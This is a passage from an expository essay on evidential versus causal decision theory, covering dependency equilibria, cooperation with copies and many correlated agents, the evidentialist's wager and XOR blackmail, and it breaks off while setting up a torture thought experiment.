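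In the constructed game, mutual defection gives each player 0, so D only weakly dominates C. C is still worth 2p, but the value of D falls to 3r, so EDT recommends cooperating when 2p is greater than 3r. This can happen even if the other player almost certainly defects. If p is 0.03 and r is 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.06 and defecting 0.03. In the standard dilemma, with the same probabilities, cooperating is worth 0.06 and defecting 1.02.

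The news term for cooperating is 2(p − r) in both games, or 0.04 with these numbers. The dominance gain from defecting is 1 in the standard dilemma, because a defector gets 1 more whatever the other player does. In the constructed game, the two actions tie if the other player defects, which the agent thinks is the most likely case. A defector gets 1 more only if the other player cooperates, so the dominance gain is r, or 0.01.

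A similar change to Newcomb's problem would replace the $1,000 with a voucher that pays $1,000 only if the opaque box contains the million. If the predictor is 99% accurate, someone who takes both boxes has a 1% chance of finding the million, so the voucher has an expected value of $10.

If both players are equally likely to cooperate overall, p − r is also the correlation coefficient between their choices. Cooperation in the standard dilemma then requires a correlation above 0.5, while in the constructed game a correlation of 0.02 can be enough. But if r is 2/3 or more, EDT never prefers C in the constructed game, because the other player is so likely to cooperate anyway that C would be worth no more than D even if the other player were certain to cooperate when you choose C.

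### Dependency equilibria

So far p and r have been one player's beliefs. An equilibrium requires a single joint distribution that suits both players. Spohn had this idea more than twenty years before he published it, but he put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He first published it in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), to show that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be rational.

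In a dependency equilibrium, each option that a player might choose has the highest expected utility given that the player chooses it. Conditional probabilities are undefined for options with probability zero, so Spohn approaches the equilibrium through distributions that give every pair of options a positive probability. Let P be a joint distribution over Ann's options and Bob's. P is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of such distributions P₁, P₂, … converges to P and, for every option a of Ann's with positive probability in P and every alternative a′,

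lim Σ Pₙ(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ lim Σ Pₙ(b | a′) u(a′, b),

where the sums run over Bob's options b. The same must hold for Bob, with the same sequence.

For a single player, *Two Notions of Best Response* defines an *evidential best response* in much the same way. An option is an evidential best response to a joint distribution if no other option has a higher conditional expected utility, perhaps after a small change to the distribution that gives every option a positive probability. An option is a *causal best response* if no other option has a higher expected utility when the same distribution over the other players' moves is used for every option.

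To find the equilibria in the standard dilemma in which both players are equally likely to cooperate, let x be that probability. If x is strictly between 0 and 1, each player might choose either option, so both must have the same value. From the previous calculation, this requires p − r = 1/2. The overall probability that the other player cooperates must also be x, so

x = xp + (1 − x)r = r + x(p − r) = r + x/2.

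Hence

P(C | D) = r = x/2,

P(C | C) = p = (1 + x)/2,

and both options are worth 1 + x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the equilibria run from certain mutual defection, worth 1 to each player, to certain mutual cooperation, worth 2. Halfway along, at x = 0.5, both players cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each player defects alone with probability 0.125.

For the constructed game, the same method gives P(C | D) = 2x/(2 + x) and P(C | C) = 3x/(2 + x), and each option is worth 6x/(2 + x).

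| x | Standard: P(C given C), P(C given D) | Value | Constructed: P(C given C), P(C given D) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55, 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.14, 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.45 | 1.9 | 0.93, 0.62 | 1.86 |

The players in the standard dilemma need a correlation of 0.5 even if they rarely cooperate. In the constructed game, the correlation is x/(2 + x), which approaches zero as cooperation becomes rarer.

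Two exact copies fit these families only at the ends. Suppose that the copies are certain to match and are equally likely to both cooperate or both defect. In the standard dilemma, cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so a player who maximises conditional expected utility would not defect with probability one half. This distribution is therefore not a dependency equilibrium, although it is a mixture of two. Mixtures of correlated equilibria, by contrast, are always correlated equilibria.

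The standard dilemma also has a family of asymmetric equilibria. In the most extreme of these, both players cooperate, both defect, or only one particular player defects, each with probability 1/3. That player has an expected payoff of 2, and the other has an expected payoff of 1. Neither can expect less than 1, because defecting guarantees at least that much.

Spohn, with Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus, later proved that if a combination of options is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium too. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so mutual cooperation is one whenever it is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium. But some dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. If each is certain that the other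 will do the opposite of what they do, both options are worth nothing to them. Neither option is better than the other, so the players are in a dependency equilibrium.

The definition specifies which beliefs are compatible with both players following EDT. These still include the belief that both will defect, so the definition doesn't require cooperation. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus note that cooperation is required only with a further rule, such as choosing an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for every player.

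Which outcomes count as equilibria also depends on how the limits are defined. In *Dependency Equilibria: Boundary Cases and Their Real Algebraic Geometry*, Irem Portakal and Daniel Windisch allow the approximating sequence to include points that are not probability distributions. Under their definition, the prisoner's dilemma also has an equilibrium in which one player defects and the other cooperates. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome because the cooperator would do better by defecting, whatever the other player did. His definition is better for studying EDT, since nobody can have beliefs that aren't probabilities.

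### A common cause for both choices

Ann's and Bob's choices are evidence about each other, but neither influences the other. Spohn explains this by tracing each choice to its causes, the agent's own beliefs and desires. Ordinary decision models don't represent these causes, because the whole model describes the agent's view of the situation. In what Spohn calls a "reflexive" model, Ann can treat her own view as another fact about the world, which may share causes with Bob's view.

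The criminals in the usual story worked together for years before the police separated them. Spohn and his colleagues argue that they had plenty of time to develop beliefs that depend on each other's, and needn't give these up in their cells. Each criminal may also know the game, what the other believes, and that the other maximises conditional expected utility. If each also knows that the other knows all this, their beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. The paper also describes ways players could gradually adjust their beliefs while deliberating, and shows that if this process settles, it can settle on such an equilibrium.

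One objection is that decision theory should treat a choice as an intervention, which cuts the action off from its earlier causes, so no common cause could connect Ann's choice with Bob's. The reply is that the choice still has causes in Ann's mind, even if the model leaves them out. This defends the correlation, but less clearly defends cooperation. Spohn says the players are free to break their "entanglement", in which case they defect, or to maintain it, in which case they can rationally cooperate. A causalist will ask why Ann shouldn't break it, since Bob's choice would stay the same and she would gain 1. The Smoking Lesion also has a common cause, and most people think Susan should smoke.

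### What self-knowledge leaves uncertain

Self-knowledge can screen off a player's choice from their partner's, just as noticing her craving screened off Susan's choice from the lesion in the Smoking Lesion. Suppose that in half of all pairs both players are trusting, and in the other half both are wary. In the constructed game, trusting people cooperate 3% of the time, independently of their partners, and wary people never do. For a player who doesn't know their own type, p is 0.03 and r is about 0.015, so EDT favours cooperating (0.06 against 0.044). But a player who knows they are trusting gives their partner a 3% chance of cooperating either way, so defecting is worth 0.09 and cooperating only 0.06. For a player who knows they are wary, the two options tie at zero. Learning one's own type may therefore remove a correlation that was just strong enough to outweigh weak dominance.

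An exact copy is a harder case. The agent can know all its beliefs, desires and principles, and know that the copy shares them, without yet knowing what it will decide. Because the copy will reason from these to the same decision, the agent's choice still gives it evidence about the copy that it could not have got from a craving or a temperament.

An agent that could instantly work out the consequences of its beliefs, desires and principles would already know its decision and, as Lewis argues in another context, would have nothing left to deliberate about. An agent that is still deliberating must be unsure about its beliefs, its utilities or the standard of rationality it will follow. That uncertainty is enough to keep the copy's choice correlated with the agent's.

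The correlation does vanish if we consider what to do *after* a decision. Suppose that each copy in the standard dilemma occasionally slips, independently of the other, and does the opposite of what it decided. An agent that has decided to cooperate can be confident that its copy has too, so cooperating is worth about 2 and defecting about 3. After a decision to defect, cooperating is worth about 0 and defecting about 1. By Jeffrey's test, only defecting is ratifiable. In the constructed game, both options are worth almost nothing after a decision to defect, but defecting is still slightly better because the copy might slip and cooperate.

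Yet if we compare the decisions themselves, deciding to cooperate is better news, with a value of about 2 rather than 1. If both copies instead cooperate with probability m, using independent coins, each expects 2m from the other's cooperation and 1 − m from its own defection, for a total of 1 + m. This is highest when m = 1, so the best news is that one has chosen to cooperate for certain. But an agent that knows m and is only waiting for its coin to land would prefer it to land on "defect".

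EDT recommends cooperating with a copy if it ranks decisions, and defecting if it ranks actions given a known decision. Ranking decisions seems more natural here, because the copies share the process that produces the decision, and an action that departs from the decision is a slip rather than a choice. In the Smoking Lesion, by contrast, once someone has noticed a craving, neither their decision nor their action is further evidence about the lesion.

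### If I had defected

Carlsmith's main argument against CDT concerns two copies that cannot slip. They are identical computer programs, running deterministically on exactly the same inputs, and each chooses between sending the other $1,000,000 and taking $1,000 for itself. Whatever one program does, the other does too, however far apart they are. If one writes a message on the whiteboard in its room, the same message appears on the other's whiteboard. Each program therefore gets a million by cooperating and a thousand by defecting, and Carlsmith finds it absurd to choose the thousand.

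Leslie (1991) describes a similar power over an exact double in another half of the universe. If I want my double to kill a bird there, I need only throw a stone at a bird here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He thinks it is just as good as true causation for making sure that things get done, although it isn't true causation.

Carlsmith adds that CDT's calculations use amounts that the agent shouldn't expect. If the agent gives its copy a 1% chance of cooperating, the expected value under CDT is $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. But the agent knows that if it cooperates, it will receive $1,000,000. Carlsmith also says the reply that worked against the argument from riches fails here, because nobody in this story is rewarding irrationality. The case for cooperating uses only what the agent knows about its situation when it chooses.

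A causalist can answer that these values are meant for comparing options, not for forecasting what the agent will receive. Defecting adds $1,000 whatever the copy does, and the CDT values differ by exactly that amount whatever probability the agent assigns to the copy cooperating. An agent that cooperates may be sure of receiving $1 million, but it would have received $1,000 more if it had defected.

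This last claim depends on what "if it had defected" means. Lewis distinguishes ordinary counterfactuals from "backtracking" ones, which reason from a different present to a different past. Suppose that both programs cooperate. In the ordinary sense, if this program had defected, everything outside its influence would have stayed the same, so its copy would still have cooperated and the defector would have received $1,001,000. In the backtracking sense, this program's code or inputs would have had to be different for it to defect. The copy would have differed in the same way, so both would have defected and received $1,000. Lewis thinks that only ordinary counterfactuals should guide choices.

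Carlsmith objects that the ordinary reading makes the agent consider a logically impossible situation, in which identical programs with identical inputs do different things. But if the programs in fact cooperate, it is also logically impossible for both to defect. Impossibility alone therefore can't be a reason to ignore one situation and consider the other. The relevant difference is that, before deciding, the agent knows enough to rule out a mismatch but not enough to rule out that both programs will defect.

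Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, instead evaluates options by imagining that the shared program had given a different answer wherever it runs. It recommends cooperating with a copy. Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this means supposing a mathematical falsehood, since what a given program outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the copy would cooperate and that it wouldn't. Schwarz knows of no good theory of such suppositions. He suggests supposing that one is *the kind of agent* who cooperates, which is at least possible.

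Schwarz thinks a player should defect against a clone. He accepts that cooperators seem to have an advantage in such games, but he would achieve this by giving the players different desires. If each cared as much about the other's payoff as about their own, mutual cooperation in the standard dilemma would be worth 4 to each player, defection by only one player 3, and mutual defection 2. Cooperating would then strictly dominate, and CDT would recommend it. This is a sensible way to design cooperative agents, but it doesn't answer the question about copies that care only about themselves.

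An agent using EDT doesn't need the counterfactual while it is unsure what it will do, because it needs only the probability of the copy's choice given each of its own. But if the agent is certain it will cooperate, the probability of the copy's choice given defection is undefined, so the agent has to consider a sequence of cases in which defecting becomes ever less likely. If the rare defections come from errors in the shared program, the copy defects too, and defecting is worth 1 in the standard dilemma. If they come from faults in one machine at a time, the copy almost certainly cooperates, and defecting is worth 3. Spohn's definition requires only that *some* suitable sequence exists, so it allows the agent to cooperate with certainty. A causalist would insist on independent faults, in which case cooperating is never better than defecting.

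## Many partly similar agents

In the standard prisoner's dilemma against one other player, EDT recommends cooperating only if the two choices are strongly correlated. With many other players, a much weaker correlation can be enough, because small changes in each player's probability of cooperating add up.

### The letter game

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game that Douglas Hofstadter invented in 1983. Twenty people get the same letter and must reply C or D without consulting one another. Each C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. The letter says that the players think in similar ways about such problems. Each player cares only about their own money.

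If everyone replies C, each player gets 19 × 2 = $38, and if everyone replies D, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. D strictly dominates C, because it pays $5 more whatever the others do.

Let p and r be the probabilities of cooperation used for the two-player game, now averaged over the other 19 players. Then

V(C) = 38p,

V(D) = 5 + 38r.

The dominance gain from defecting is 5, and the news term for cooperating is 38(p − r). EDT therefore recommends cooperating when p − r exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. With n players, the threshold is 5/(2(n − 1)).

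| Players | p − r must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 (impossible) |
| 4 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0000025 |

In other words, cooperating must raise the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. Three exact copies among the other 19 players would be enough, even if the remaining 16 were certain to defect, because the agent would get $6 by cooperating along with its copies and $5 by defecting along with them.

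The threshold can fall further if D only weakly dominates C. Suppose that a defector gets the $5 only if at least one other player cooperates, and that C and D both pay nothing if no other player cooperates. In a game with only 20 players, if each of the others independently has a 0.1% chance of cooperating given that the agent defects, the dominance gain falls from $5 to about 9 cents. EDT then recommends cooperating when p − r exceeds about 0.0025.

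Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, and 14 of them defected. One defector, Scott Buresh, noticed he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed the others felt the same, calculated what he would earn if a third of them cooperated, and found that defecting paid more. He treated his inclination as evidence about the other players, but once he had taken it into account, he did not treat his final choice as further evidence. The tickle defence uses the same reasoning.

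Information about the other players can also remove the correlation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Cooperating is then worth about $2 and defecting about $7. Defecting would also earn $5 more if the postal worker had said that everyone else would cooperate. Each player can use a prediction to earn more, but if all of them hear one, they all defect and earn less than if nobody had heard one.

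### Where the correlation could come from

One possible source of evidence that two agents will choose alike is a history of making the same choices over a whole class of problems. But a high rate of agreement isn't enough. Two people who always defect agree every time, but their record doesn't show what one would do if the other cooperated. Two people who both cooperate whenever the stakes are low may also agree every time, but an agent that knows the stakes can predict the other's choice from the stakes alone. Agreement on problems where the agent couldn't foresee its own choice would be better evidence.

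A choice can also be evidence about how common that choice is. Suppose a player thinks every share of cooperators in the population is equally likely, and regards itself as a typical member. By the usual rule for updating on a sample, p is then 2/3 and r is 1/3. If the player has watched N other people from this population choose in an earlier game, p − r falls to 1/(N + 3). In the 20-player game, EDT still recommends cooperating after four observations, when p − r is 1/7, but recommends defecting after five, when it is 1/8. With a million other players, it would take almost 400,000 observations before EDT recommended defecting.

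The assumption that the player is typical may be harder to justify. Hofstadter used "superrationality" to mean cooperating on the grounds that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. As Oesterheld points out, someone who cooperates for this reason learns nothing about people who reject the argument. If only a tenth of the population takes the argument seriously, a p − r of 1/3 within that tenth is about 0.03 across the whole population, too little for the 20-player game.

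A player called Dennis cannot exploit the correlation by deciding that everyone except people called Dennis should cooperate. The others have the same reason to make an exception for themselves, so his decision is evidence that they will too.

Shared source code can provide much stronger evidence, even without a record of past behaviour. For Carlsmith's identical programs, p is 1 and r is 0, provided the agent knows that the code is the same and that any differences between the inputs don't matter. A different font in the letter probably wouldn't change the answer, but a different sum of money might. For programs that share only part of their code, there is no accepted way to turn the overlap into a probability. One changed line could reverse the decision, and thousands of others might not affect it.

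### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld doubts that this kind of reasoning matters much between people on Earth, who can usually talk, build reputations and learn about one another. He applies it instead to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain vast numbers of agents who can never interact. If an agent's cooperating raised each of a billion such agents' probability of cooperating by one percentage point, the agent should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if it does.

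These agents can't send one another anything, but they may care about what happens elsewhere. Suppose an agent wants only to reduce suffering, and there is little suffering left nearby. It can produce 1 unit of value by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who also value art or knowledge. Producing what those agents value would be evidence that similar agents in places full of suffering are helping to reduce it. This is usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL).

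Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives the idea a game-theoretic form. Each agent has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances. An agent of type t gives probability p(t′ | t) to any other particular agent being of type t′. Let α be what agents would do by default and β a proposed compromise, and let u(t′, t, β) be the value, by type t's standards, of what an agent of type t′ does under the compromise. If there are very many agents, what any one of them does on its own hardly matters. The compromise is then better for type t when

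Σ p(t′ | t) [u(t′, t, β) − u(t′, t, α)] > p(t | t) [u(t, t, α) − u(t, t, β)],

where the sum runs over all the *other* types. The left side is what type t gains from their help. The right side is its loss from having other agents of type t compromise too.

For example, there might be two types, where compromising lowers the payoff of an agent's own type by 1 unit and raises the other type's by 3. Compromising is then worthwhile for an agent if it assigns each of the other agents a probability above 1/4 of being the other type. An agent that is certain all the others share its type has no reason to compromise.

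This calculation assumes that the value each agent produces can be added up, which would be wrong for someone who cares about *average* wellbeing across the universe. It also assumes that the agents' choices are correlated. To represent the agents' beliefs about this correlation, Treutlein extends Spohn's dependency equilibria to agents who are uncertain about one another's types. As in the prisoner's dilemma, any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is then a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein leaves open how to judge whether two agents' decisions depend on each other.

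### Dividing the gains

Agents with different goals must also settle on the same compromise without communicating. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Every unit either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. If Alice spends x units on Bob's goals and Bob spends y, Bob gets √(2x) + √(2y), so each person's first units help him most. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

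In the efficient outcomes, Alice and Bob spend the same amount on Bob. For instance, if each spends 2 units on him, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. Both do better than before if this amount is between 1.25 and 2.5, but Alice prefers a lower amount and Bob a higher one.

Treutlein suggests choosing the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a compromise. In this case, each player spends about 1.85 on Bob, Alice gets about 11.3, and Bob gets about 3.84.

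EDT recommends this to Alice only if her giving up 1.85 units is evidence that Bob is giving up about 3.15. Because these are different actions, the similarity between Alice and Bob isn't enough to establish that link. Treutlein hopes that agents who reason alike will find the same bargaining solution natural. That seems less secure than expecting a copy to give the same answer to the same question.

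Oesterheld proposed rescaling everyone's utilities to make them comparable and then maximising a common weighted sum. Treutlein agrees that in an efficient compromise, all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum, but objects that setting the weights by rescaling can leave some of them worse off than if they had not cooperated.

The Nash bargaining solution has its own problems. It depends on what counts as the outcome without a compromise, which is unclear when nobody is actually bargaining. Some groups of agents might also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

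### The evidentialist's wager

Large numbers of correlated agents may matter even to someone who thinks that EDT is probably wrong. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue as follows:

1. Informed people disagree about decision theory, so nobody should be certain of CDT.
2. Someone who is unsure between two theories should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake.
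3. The stakes are comparable, because EDT and CDT can assign the same values to outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they use.
4. For an altruist, correlated agents raise the stakes according to EDT but not according to CDT.
5. If there are enough of these agents, an altruist should therefore follow EDT, even while thinking CDT much more likely to be correct.

Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. One box contains a dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the other contains ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing is worth 9.9 lives under EDT and two-boxing 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth 1 life more than one-boxing.

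An agent that gives EDT a probability of 1% would weigh 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 for one-boxing against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for two-boxing, and take both boxes. It would one-box if the stakes for EDT were more than 11.25 times as high. If the agent's choice raises the probability that each correlated agent one-boxes by one percentage point, the two sides are equal when 1,025 other agents face the same problem. MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be more than that over the whole future.

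The second step is controversial. To support it, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book that proves which decision theory is correct. Paying $5 to read it seems sensible when lives are at stake. Yet under EDT, buying the book and then one-boxing is worse than one-boxing straight away, and under CDT the same is true of two-boxing. If the only relevant "ought" came from the correct theory, nobody should buy the book. The main difficulty is that someone unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure how to hedge between them, and then how to hedge between ways of hedging. MacAskill and colleagues don't solve this problem and conclude only that altruists should usually follow EDT *if* they should hedge.

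### Evil twins and contrary agents

Some correlated agents would instead lower the stakes for EDT. In another of their examples, the agent can take $10,000 for charity, and a second box may hold another $20,000. An evil twin faces the same problem with half the amounts, always makes the same choice, and gives its money to a cause that cancels the charity's work dollar for dollar. CDT still favours two-boxing by $10,000, but the twin cuts EDT's preference for one-boxing from $9,600 to $4,800. Agents with good goals could have a similar effect if they tended to two-box when the agent one-boxed.

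In the medical version, let S be the total change in the other agents' probabilities of one-boxing when the agent one-boxes, counting changes for agents with opposed goals as negative. EDT then favours one-boxing by 8.8 × (1 + S) lives. With 1,025 friendly agents and a change of 0.01 each, S is 10.25. If S is below −1, EDT recommends two-boxing.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if the two sorts of agent exactly balanced. If either sort were more common, a great deal would be at stake for EDT. But EDT uses the agent's *expected* value of S. If an agent thinks S is equally likely to be 1,000 or −1,000, its expected value is zero, and the stakes are the same as if the other agents didn't exist. The wager therefore needs evidence about which sort is more common.

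There is some evidence that not many agents choose the opposite way from the agent who is deciding. MacAskill and colleagues treat the agent's own choice as ordinary inductive evidence about what others do. Oesterheld adds a mathematical limit on how anti-correlated players can be. Three players can't all be perfectly anti-correlated with one another, since if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. More generally, if all n players are equally likely to cooperate, the average correlation between two of them cannot be below −1/(n − 1). For an average player in the letter game, cooperating can therefore lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most 1, but can raise it by as many as 19. For a particular player, cooperating could still lower the number by more than 1.

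This limit doesn't apply to goals. For cures, the objection still looks weak, because presumably far more agents want to save lives than to prevent lives from being saved. The objection is more serious for decisions that affect distant agents whose values we can hardly guess. Suppose S is either a million or minus a million, and the agent gives the positive figure a probability of 0.501. The expected value of S is then 2,000, so the wager succeeds. If the probability were 0.499, EDT would recommend two-boxing just as firmly. Few people could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other.

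### Do people reason this way?

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2015), in *Evidential Equilibria*, propose that many people treat their own choices as signs of what similar people will do. They give each player a "social projection function", which maps each strategy the player might adopt to what the player expects others to do. A causal reasoner's function is constant. In an evidential equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy according to their own function. Unlike in a dependency equilibrium, the players' expectations needn't be consistent with each other, and some may be wrong.

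In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who expects the other to match their own probability of cooperating, x, has an expected payoff of 4 + 2x + 2x². This is highest at x = 1, so two such players both cooperate, and their expectations are correct.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard this reasoning as a useful heuristic but not as valid inference. Their argument applies the dominance principle without requiring probabilistic independence, so it won't persuade defenders of EDT.

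The most striking evidence comes from Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), who had people play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and sometimes told them what the other player had chosen. The defection rate was 97% when players knew that the other had defected, 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Other researchers have replicated the pattern.

If people simply wanted to return kindness, they would have cooperated most after learning that the other player had cooperated. EDT can explain why they didn't, because someone who already knows the other player's choice learns nothing about it from their own. Alternatively, people who are uncertain may not work through both cases, and so fail to notice that they would defect in either.

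People's stated beliefs also partly fit the theory. According to a review by Joachim Krueger that al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite, cooperators give others a probability of 0.6 to 0.7 of cooperating, and defectors give others a similar probability of defecting. But this correlation may be too weak to make cooperating the better choice. If p is 0.7 and r is 0.3, cooperating in al-Nowaihi and Dhami's game is worth 5.6 and defecting is worth 5.8. With the same beliefs in the constructed game, where defecting only weakly dominates, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting is worth 0.9.

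These beliefs come from different people, so they may not match what any one person would expect after each choice. The direction of influence is also unclear, since people may cooperate because they expect others to.

Surveys of American voters are also open to several explanations. In 1980, 87% of Jimmy Carter's supporters expected him to win, and 80% of Ronald Reagan's supporters expected Reagan to win. They may have taken their own votes as evidence of how others would vote, or they may have been hopeful or had like-minded friends. In 1972, when George McGovern was far behind, only 25% of his supporters expected him to win, so public information can outweigh the tendency to expect one's own candidate to win.

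Al-Nowaihi and Dhami put the rate of cooperation in one-shot dilemmas at 50% or more, and attribute it to a mixture of evidential and causal reasoners. The figures they cite vary more than this suggests. In a study by Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange, 37% of students and 56% of prison inmates cooperated. Shafir and Tversky found that 63% defected, so 37% cooperated.

A recent experiment suggests that some cooperation may instead come from concern for the other players' payoffs. *Unrewarded Cooperation* (Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, 2025) found high rates of cooperation in a game where neither option benefited the player more. Misplaced optimism about the other players couldn't explain this result.

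## Choices that cost money and change nothing

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem, or cooperate with a copy, can defend their choice by pointing to the money they end up with. In the next three cases, agents who follow EDT pay and get nothing for it, and many defenders of one-boxing think these agents should refuse to pay.

Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, takes the complaint to be that EDT favours acts that bring good news, even if they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind, but Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think it is a poor example. FDT also recommends one-boxing, but it does so because it treats the forecast as depending on the agent's decision procedure, which has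 nothing to do with good news. A better test would be a case where EDT recommends something that both CDT and FDT reject.

### A letter about termites

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the following is true:

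- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

In the letter, the predictor explains this rule and asks for the $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this version and calls it "XOR blackmail", after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". Suppose the letter arrives.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1,001,000 | −1,000 |
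| Refuse | −1,000,000 | 0 |

Refusing strictly dominates paying, since it saves $1,000 in each column. The predictor isn't threatening to do anything, and the money won't get rid of any termites.

But given the letter, the probability of termites is 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so it recommends paying. The dominance gain from refusing is $1,000, and the news term for paying is $1,000,000.

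The predictor creates this correlation by sending the letter in only two of the four possible cases, so no common cause is needed. Before the letter arrives, the homeowner's willingness to pay is no evidence about termites. Similarly, if a college admitted only applicants who were good at either sport or mathematics but not both, the two talents would be perfectly negatively correlated among its students, even if they were unrelated among the applicants.

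The tickle defence doesn't help here. Suppose the homeowner knows herself so well that, on receiving the letter, she is 99.9% sure that she will pay, and therefore 99.9% sure that she has no termites. Refusing would still be conclusive evidence of termites, so she pays $1,000 to become certain of something she was already 99.9% sure of.

Self-knowledge can even make things worse. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. Taking the $100 is better by $99 whether or not a ray has struck. But if the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence of a ray and has an evidential value of about −$900, so the agent takes the $1, which confirms its belief.

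Yudkowsky and Soares say that Jeffrey's ratifiability test can't stop EDT from paying the blackmailer either. Whether they are right depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts the final act, refusing is evidence of termites even after a decision to pay, so paying is ratifiable. If it forecasts only the decision, and the homeowner occasionally slips when carrying it out, paying is no longer ratifiable. After deciding to pay, she knows that she has no termites and would do better to refuse, so only refusing is ratifiable.

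### Deciding before the letter arrives

The usual reply to EDT is that an agent choosing its policy in advance would refuse. Here are the four possibilities before the predictor does anything:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Unwilling to pay | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If termites have probability p, a policy of paying costs the homeowner an extra $1,000 × (1 − p) on average. EDT also recommends a policy of refusing if the two are compared before the letter comes, because termites are equally probable under both. A follower of EDT would therefore commit to refusing if she could do so at that point.

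The expected loss was much larger in the original version, "Evidential Blackmail", from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An artificial agent that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly demands $100 million under the same rule. The researcher can collect 99.6% of the time from an agent that is willing to pay, so that agent's expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that isn't.

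The low probability of a scandal offers some protection against an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that refuses after getting the message should give the scandal a probability of only about 28%, because the predictor more likely made a mistake. The expected loss from refusing is then about $43 million, so even EDT recommends refusing. EDT recommends paying only if the accuracy is above about 99.8%. For termites with a prior probability of 50%, an accuracy above 50.05% is enough, as in Newcomb's problem.

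A defender of EDT could answer that advance planning is irrelevant once the letter has arrived. At that point, the homeowner either pays and has a sound house or refuses and has termites, and she would much rather be in the first situation. But this comparison leaves out people who would pay but have termites, since they never get a letter. If we count them, people who would pay have termites exactly as often as people who would refuse.

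CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay. CDT treats the presence of termites as fixed, so paying only loses $1,000. According to FDT, a different response to the letter would have changed whether the predictor sent it, but not whether the house had termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT's answer involves an odd supposition, because a homeowner with termites who follows CDT would say that she would still have received the letter if she had paid, which means that an infallible predictor would have been wrong.

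Planning ahead can also help against ordinary threats. In Soares and Fallenstein's "Counterfactual Blackmail", a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will do this only if confident that the agent will pay. A known policy of refusing would prevent the threat, but CDT recommends paying once the virus is out. Unlike the homeowner's $1,000 payment, which prevents nothing, paying at that point prevents a larger loss, so it isn't dominated.

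### Paying to see more red lights

The termite case relies on an extraordinary predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein constructed another, called Torture, in which the agent only has to predict himself.

Captors abduct John and toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed. If it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell where a light flashes. After heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. After tails, these probabilities are reversed.

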